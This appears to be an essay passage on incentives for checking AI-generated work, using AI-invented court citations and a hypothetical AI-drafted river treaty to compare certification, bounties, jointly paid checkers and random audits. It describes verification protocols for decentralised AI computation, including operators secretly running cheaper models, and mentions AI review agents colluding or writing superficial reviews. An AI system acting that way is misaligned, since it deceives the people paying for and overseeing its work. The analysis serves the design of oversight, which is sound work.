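New evidence can also let a model catch its own mistakes. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a model may detect an error it made earlier if it tests one claim at a time, looks up a source it had not used, or compares several conflicting answers. Upstream country A has its own gauge records, so even the model that wrote the draft could, given those records, detect that it had misread A's past use. But if all ten delegations have the same rainfall records, none of them can give its AI new evidence about the forecast.

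Opponents may also end up with similar checkers because each wants the best one. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, a mixed group of strong and weak models contained more independent information than the three leading models, but its majority was right slightly less often (91.5% versus 93.3%). A delegation that chooses a weaker but unusual checker may help the other nine by catching a common error their models miss, but it is harmed if that checker overlooks errors in its own allotment. Variety among checkers is therefore also a public good, and rivals have little reason to supply it.

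### From partners to rivals

The people in the Berlin experiments shared a goal, and nobody gained from a partner's failure. Delegations differ from them most when an error is one-sided. A country that misses an error against it loses water, and its government will know which delegation was supposed to protect its allotment. This resembles the condition in which people expected individual feedback and did not loaf. When an error is common, all ten governments suffer and none can easily tell who should have found it, which is closer to the joint evaluation under which people loafed.

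Complacency should carry over to opponents more readily, since it depends on the machine's record, which is the same for both sides. In *Withers*, both sides in a lawsuit filed briefs with AI errors. If the robot experiment is a guide, a stronger motive to check may not help much. Participants spent as much time as people working alone and believed they were trying hard, so they would have had no sign that they needed to look more closely. A delegation can pay for more hours of checking, but it is harder to ensure that the checkers are attentive.

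Rivals have one advantage over partners in that they have good reason to distrust each other. A partner who marks no errors has probably found none, but a rival may keep quiet about an error in its own favour, so its silence is no reason to check less carefully. But people don't always act on this. In the dog-custody case, one side's lawyer copied the other side's invented rulings into the order that the judge signed.

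## Which rules get someone to check?

A party checks a shared output when it expects the check to save it more time or money than the check takes. A rule can therefore lead to more checking by increasing the losses from a missed error, paying people who find errors, or making checks easier to do. Courts, scientists and engineers have tried or proposed rules of all three kinds.

### Make the producer certify the output

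Court rules usually put the duty to check on whoever files the document. The Florida Supreme Court's *In re* (2026), an order of 28 May, makes everyone who signs a filing, including people without lawyers, declare that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". If the declaration is false, a judge can reprimand the signer, make them pay costs, strike the document or dismiss the case. The order replaced differing local rules, and it bars Florida's courts from adding their own requirements to disclose AI use.

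Some judges elsewhere ask for more. The law firm Sidley (2026) describes an order by Marcia Crone, a federal judge in Texas, that requires anyone who drafts a pleading with AI to attach a certificate disclosing this and confirming that they independently verified the text. Another judge, Love, presumes that a party who files no certificate is declaring that it used no AI.

A filer who skips the check pays a penalty only if the document contains an error and somebody discovers it. If *p* is the chance of an error, *d* the chance of discovery, *F* the penalty and *c* the cost of checking, a filer with nothing else to lose checks when

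p · d · F > c

With a 5% error rate, a penalty of 1,000 and a check that costs 10, the chance of discovery has to exceed 20%. If a better AI cuts the error rate to 0.5%, the penalty has to exceed 2,000 even when discovery is certain. A certificate still depends on other people's checks, because without them nobody would learn that it was false.

Critics say such rules add nothing. A columnist in the NY Daily Record (2026) finds Florida's new wording close to absurd, since lawyers obviously had to cite real law already. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, considered a special rule on AI and decided against it. In its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court reminded lawyers that existing rules already require accuracy and that "I used AI" is no excuse. In February the Fifth Circuit (2026) fined a lawyer $2,500 for failing to verify an AI-written brief and for being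 less than forthcoming about it, so it evidently didn't need a certificate to punish her. A certificate may do more for people without lawyers, who often don't know that AI invents cases.

The evidence that penalties deter invented citations is weak. Liu and colleagues found over 1,000 filings with such citations, and the number rose each year even though several judges had raised penalties because milder ones had not worked. Charlotin's counts fell during 2026, but he attributes the drop mainly to better AI. Researchers could run a cleaner test in Florida by comparing how filings changed there after the state's rule took effect in June 2026 with how they changed in another state over the same period.

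In the river example, the commission that runs the AI system could certify the draft's citations and arithmetic, but it is unlikely to accept a penalty for errors in a thirty-year forecast. The penalty doesn't depend on whom an error hurts, so in principle a certificate also covers errors that hurt outsiders. But the penalty applies only if somebody complains, and the ten delegations have no reason to complain that the draft leaves too little water for the delta.

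### Make the opponent share the duty

Judges can also push the side that receives a filing to check it. They usually do this by awarding reimbursement to opponents who report invented citations and denying it to those who missed them. In October 2026, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI errors, after he gave them the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money directly.

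Repaying the cost of a check is a weak incentive on its own, because opposing lawyers are repaid only when they find an error. If a check costs 10 and 5% of briefs contain an error, a lawyer recovers an average of 0.5 per brief checked. To break even, the lawyer would need an award of 200 for each error found, which is twenty times the cost of a check.

Refusing to award legal fees can have a larger effect. Suppose the winner of a frivolous appeal could recover 1,000 in fees only if it had reported the fakes. Not looking then costs the winner 50 on average, five times the cost of a check. In Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty* (2025), consulting attorney Joe Stephens draws this lesson from *Noland* and calls detection a form of financial self-defence. *Noland* is an imperfect example because the opponents had also failed to document their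 fees.

American lawyers have no formal duty to check the other side's citations. In *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations*, Hoffee and Berman (2026) conclude that the federal rules on signed filings would not support penalizing a lawyer for missing an opponent's fake citation, unless the lawyer repeated it in a signed response. UIC Law Library notes that lawyers must report serious misconduct they know about but need not look for it. This gives lawyers who would rather not report misconduct some reason not to look.

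April Dawson, an associate dean at North Carolina Central University School of Law, told the ABA Journal that lawyers already have a duty to check the cases their opponents cite. She said they must represent their clients zealously, which includes reading those cases carefully, and anyone who does so will notice when a case doesn't exist. The judge in *Nuvola* similarly wrote that both sides must do a basic check of each other's citations and that the court should not be "the last line of defense", but she did not punish the lawyer who had failed to check.

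Thomas Wilkinson, of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, calls it "somewhat of a slippery slope" to punish lawyers whose own filings are accurate. These lawyers did not sign the false document or make a false statement to the court. The Volokh Conspiracy adds that, apart from the cost to the client, a lawyer who has already won the main argument may not want to seem too harsh by pressing a minor point.

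Dawson's argument is convincing for the rulings that decide a case, since a lawyer can't answer them without reading them. It is weaker for the many citations that support undisputed points. If checking a brief costs $500 and 2% of briefs cite an invented case, opponents who check every brief would spend $25,000 for each bad one they find. The filer could prevent the error for less, because a filer should read those cases anyway. Wilkinson's objection is strongest against fines. Refusing to award fees is easier to defend, because a party that wants money for the trouble a false brief caused should be able to show that it dealt with the falsehood.

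Refusing all relief, as in the dog-custody case, is much harsher. The loss then falls on a client who had no practical way to check their lawyer's work.

The river treaty could include a similar rule: a country that had the records and signed anyway can't reopen its allotment later. This would give each country a stronger reason to find one-sided errors before signing. But if the treaty contained a common error, the rule would punish all ten countries by holding them to a treaty that allots more water than the river carries.

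### Name one checker and split the bill

The ten delegations could instead hire one hydrology institute to check the whole draft and publish its findings to all of them at the same time. Everyone would then know who was supposed to check. In the volunteer's dilemma, having a single known checker reduced the total cost from 100 to 10 at the 5% error rate. At the 0.5% rate, no country would pay for a check alone, but the ten together expect to lose 50. If they split the cost of a check, each would pay 1 to avoid an expected loss of 5.

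Each would still rather let the other nine pay. The simplest solution is to collect the money before the AI system writes anything, and to hire nobody unless all ten contribute. Equal shares are reasonable if the stakes are equal. If they aren't, each country could pay in proportion to what it stands to lose. For example, if the country at the river's mouth would lose 5,000 and the others 1,000 each, it would pay about 3.6 of the 10 and the others about 0.7 each.

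A single checker can be careless, and those who hire it will probably stop checking for themselves. If the institute misses a fifth of the errors, the ten countries still expect to lose 100 at the 5% rate, ten times the institute's fee. Hiring a second institute, whose misses are independent of the first's, would cut this loss to 20 for another 10 in fees.

The checker may also come to depend on the company whose AI it examines, because it needs permission to test the model or hopes for work later. Suppose an honest report on the clause that favours the company's forecasting service would cost the company 500 in sales. The company could offer the institute far more than the delegations' 10 to judge the clause harmless. The delegations can reduce this risk by choosing and paying the checker themselves, forbidding it to take money from the company for some years, and publishing its reasoning.

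*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) discusses the same danger among AI agents that review scientific work. Evaluators may favour particular operators (the people or organisations that run the agents), so Törnberg would base evaluators' authority on their past performance, record their decisions and allow independent appeals. He also warns that performance scores can encourage conformity and concentrate power among established evaluators. He cites no measurements of how often any of this happens. Srinivasan and colleagues provide better evidence that naming one checker works, but it comes from experiments with AI teams.

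A jointly paid checker works best for common errors. It will look for outsider errors only if the delegations, who write its instructions, tell it to.

### Pay a reward for each error found

With a bounty, anyone with the right skills might check. The ten countries could offer a reward *B* for each error that a neutral panel confirms. A search is worthwhile when its chance of success, p, times *B* exceeds its cost. If a search costs 10, *B* must exceed 200 when p is 5% and 2,000 when p is 0.5%. Even the larger reward is reasonable for a common error that would cost the ten countries 10,000. If only the first finder is paid and two equally fast teams are searching, the reward must be twice as large.

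For disclosure to pay better than silence, the bounty must also exceed any hush money. In the earlier example, a delegation could get 225 for keeping quiet about the flattering forecast.

The main practical problem is worthless reports, since an AI checker can produce hundreds of them at almost no cost. At the rates in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, if 2% of citations were wrong, only about 4% of GPT-5's warnings would be real errors. With a bounty of 200 for each real error, someone who submitted every warning would still earn an average of 8 per report, and the panel would have to read them all.

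A refundable deposit discourages this. If a reporter has a chance *q* of being right and loses a deposit *D* when wrong, reporting pays only when

q · B > (1 − q) · D

If *q* is 4% and *B* is 200, any deposit above 8.3 makes unexamined warnings unprofitable. With a deposit of 10, a person who has read the source and is 90% sure still expects to gain about 179. A bounty of 2,000 would require a deposit of more than 83, which fishers in the delta might not have. The panel could therefore let each person submit a few reports without a deposit.

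A bounty can also tempt people to create errors. An employee of the AI company could slip a mistake into the draft and share the reward with a friend who reports it. The panel can pay only for errors that somebody can prove, so it may pay for fifty misplaced page numbers but not for a well-founded doubt about the rainfall model.

American fee awards mostly repay work, so they are weak evidence of what a real reward would achieve. Törnberg proposes rewarding replications and serious challenges in AI-run science, but leaves open how to do this without attracting noise or strategic complaints. Bounties suit common errors and are one of the few remedies that can reach outsider errors. But the ten countries have no reason to fund rewards for discoveries that would leave them with less water, so someone else, such as a development bank or an environmental group, would have to fund them.

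### Audit the checkers

A hired checker can take the fee and skip the work. Suppose this saves it *c*. An auditor inspects a random share *a* of its checks and imposes a penalty *F* whenever it finds that the checker did nothing. Skipping then costs a · F on average, so the checker does the work when

a · F > c

If a check costs 10 and the auditor audits 2% of required checks, the penalty for skipping one must exceed 10/0.02, or 500, to make checking worthwhile. If each audit also costs 10, auditing adds an average of only 0.2 per check.

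This assumes that the auditor can tell whether the checker did the work. Often the auditor can see only whether the checker missed an error, so an audit can catch a lazy checker only when the document contains an error. If 5% of documents contain errors, only one audit in twenty catches a lazy checker, and the penalty must exceed 10,000. At 0.5%, it must exceed 100,000, which few checkers could pay.

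Planted errors solve this problem. If the auditor puts a known mistake into 2% of the documents, a checker that skips the work misses it every time, so a penalty just above 500 is enough however good the AI becomes. Careful checkers miss some planted errors too. If they find 80% of them, the penalty must exceed 625, and the fee must rise by about 2.5 to cover their occasional fines.

Planted errors can also be used to estimate a checker's recall. If the commission plants 20 errors in the river draft and the institute finds 18, along with 45 real ones, its recall is about 90%. The draft therefore probably contained about 50 real errors, of which about five remain. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. In Liu and colleagues' tests with inserted errors, GPT-5 caught 95% of altered quotations but only 53% of wrong page numbers, so a test made up of altered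 quotations would have greatly overestimated its ability to catch wrong page numbers.

The commission must also remove every planted error before the signing. A neutral party should hold a sealed list of them from the start. Otherwise, a country caught altering a figure could say the change was only a test.

Random audits are most advanced in decentralised computing networks, where strangers run AI models for pay. Besides lazy verifiers, these networks have to guard against operators who run a smaller model than the customer paid for. Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, cite a finding that in most such systems each validator does best by cheating some of the time, as in the inspection game. Their protocol fixes the chance of an audit in advance instead of waiting for somebody to complain:

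1. The network picks a computer at random to run the model and report the result.
2. With a preset probability *p*, the protocol orders an audit. Otherwise it pays the computer and the round ends.
3. In an audit, randomly chosen validators repeat the computation without seeing the first result or one another's.
4. If all the results match, everyone gets paid. If they differ, an arbitration decides who was honest, and each dishonest party loses a deposit.

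In the version for AI models, with one validator per audit, everyone does best by being honest if

p > C / ((1 − r)(R + S))

where *C* is the cost of the computation, *R* the reward, *S* the penalty and *r* the share of the network that a cheater controls. A cheater loses both the reward and the deposit, so R + S plays the part of *F*. With no accomplices, a cost of 10 and a 2% audit rate again require more than 500. If the cheater controls a fifth of the network, the figure rises to 625, because an audit may land on an accomplice.

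*VeriLLM* reduces the computation needed for each repetition. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, but a verifier that already has the finished text can process all of it in a single pass. *VeriLLM* estimates that this takes about 1% as much computation as the original run, although its formula gives that figure only when the answer is about 99 times as long as the question. Each verifier commits in advance to a digital fingerprint of the model's internal values, and a random draw then decides which of those values it must reveal. A verifier whose values differ too much from the original ones loses its deposit. The computers can't tell whether they are producing an answer or verifying one, so they can't reserve their effort for just one of those tasks.

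Both protocols depend on repeatable computation. Computers that run the same model on the same input get the same result, or nearly the same, so a mismatch is evidence of cheating or a fault. By contrast, two honest hydrologists can disagree about whether the last thirty years were unusually wet, and a rule that fined them for disagreeing would encourage each to report whatever they expected the other to say. The protocols also confirm only that the promised model produced the answer. They would not catch a river forecast based on the wrong rainfall years, because every computer would reproduce the mistake.

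Audits can therefore keep a hired checker looking for one-sided, common and outsider errors, provided that an auditor can determine the right answer. They can't do this for judgements about the forecast, except where the auditor planted the mistake and so knows the answer.

### Tie use to contribution

A group can't stop free-riders from benefiting from a published check, but it can withhold something else they want. In November 2026 Törnberg proposed an "evaluate-to-publish" system for journals in which AI agents write and review the papers. Operators earn credits for adequate reviews and editorial decisions, and each submission uses up credits in proportion to the evaluation it needs. If each paper needs three reviews, an operator that submits 100 papers must supply work worth 300 reviews. The capacity to check then grows with the number of papers, which should relieve the pressure that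 You and colleagues describe in peer review.

Credits reward the act of reviewing, and an AI agent can write a plausible review in seconds. Törnberg expects superficial reviews, collusion between operators and barriers to newcomers, and suggests that journals also review the reviews. The audit condition applies here too, since a journal could inspect a small random share of reviews and deduct many credits for each bad one. To limit shared blind spots, Törnberg would choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. He runs a non-profit journal, MoltJournal, that uses these principles, but he reports no results and presents the idea as something to test.

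In the river negotiations, a delegation might earn the right to propose amendments by checking a clause that the commission assigns at random. Clauses that nobody would choose to check, such as the drought formula, would then get a checker. The threat of exclusion is weaker than in a journal, though, because the countries may negotiate only once in a generation. A delegation that checks only to earn its turn also has no reason to report an outsider error that benefits it.

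### Make checks cheaper for everyone

If open data and shared tools cut the cost of a check from 10 to 1, a single party keeps checking until the error rate falls below 0.1% instead of 1%. At an error rate of 0.5%, ten allies who would never have checked before now leave an output unchecked about 17% of the time. Two opponents now both check, because each expects to lose 2.5 through errors against them, which is more than the cost of checking. Catalini and colleagues argue for public investment in such tools.

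Free access to case law makes checking easier but doesn't guarantee it. American judgments belong to the public, but the federal courts' own system charges by the page. Liu and colleagues contrast this with Canada, where one tribunal remarked that confirming a case takes only "a simple search" on the free CanLII database. They fear that heavier penalties without such access will drive people who can't afford a lawyer away from AI. But some people don't search even when it's free, as the fictitious cases in Canadian filings show.

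Shared tools can also protect people who had no part in the original dispute. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that after the judge in *Mata* attached one of the invented opinions to his ruling as a warning, Westlaw and Lexis both copied the text into their databases and added links from it to other fake cases. Within days they had replaced the text with an image and a disclaimer. Both now put a notice on rulings that discuss invented citations and try to keep those citations from linking to anything. By 5 June 2026 the notices covered 889 rulings on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw. Only one other court has since cited the invented opinion, and it did so to describe the danger. One correction by each publisher protects every later reader, but only from fakes that a court has already exposed.

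For the river, the most useful shared resource would be a public archive of gauge readings from all ten countries, because a downstream country could use it to prove that the draft exaggerates its neighbour's past use. A free AI checker would help the smallest delegations most, but if all ten relied on it, they would all miss the errors it misses. Making checks easier also doesn't give the delegations a reason to look for errors that hurt only outsiders, although open data would let outsiders look for themselves.

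### Fitting the rules to the river agreement

Before anyone checks, nobody knows which errors the draft contains. But the delegations can predict whom an error in a given clause would hurt, so they can choose a rule for each part of the text.

| Part of the draft | Likely kind of error | Who would check | Rules that give them a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past use and allotments | One-sided | Each country, for its own figures | Open gauge records, and no reopening of figures that a country could have checked |
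| Flow forecast and total of the allotments | Common | Two institutes that all ten countries pay | Planted errors, random audits, and a bounty for anyone who finds what the institutes missed |
| Minimum flow for the delta | Outsider | Fishers, scientists and environmental groups | Publication before the signing, open data, and a bounty that somebody outside the talks funds |

A certificate from the commission would be useful for the draft's citations and sums. Random assignment could cover clauses such as the drought formula.

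The ten countries should find it easiest to agree on the rules in the first two rows before the AI system writes the draft, because none of them yet knows which mistakes will favour it and each expects to gain from having errors found. But all ten know from the start that they gain if the minimum flow is too low, so somebody else has to insist on the rule in the third row. A bank could do this by lending money for the dams only if the countries publish the draft first.
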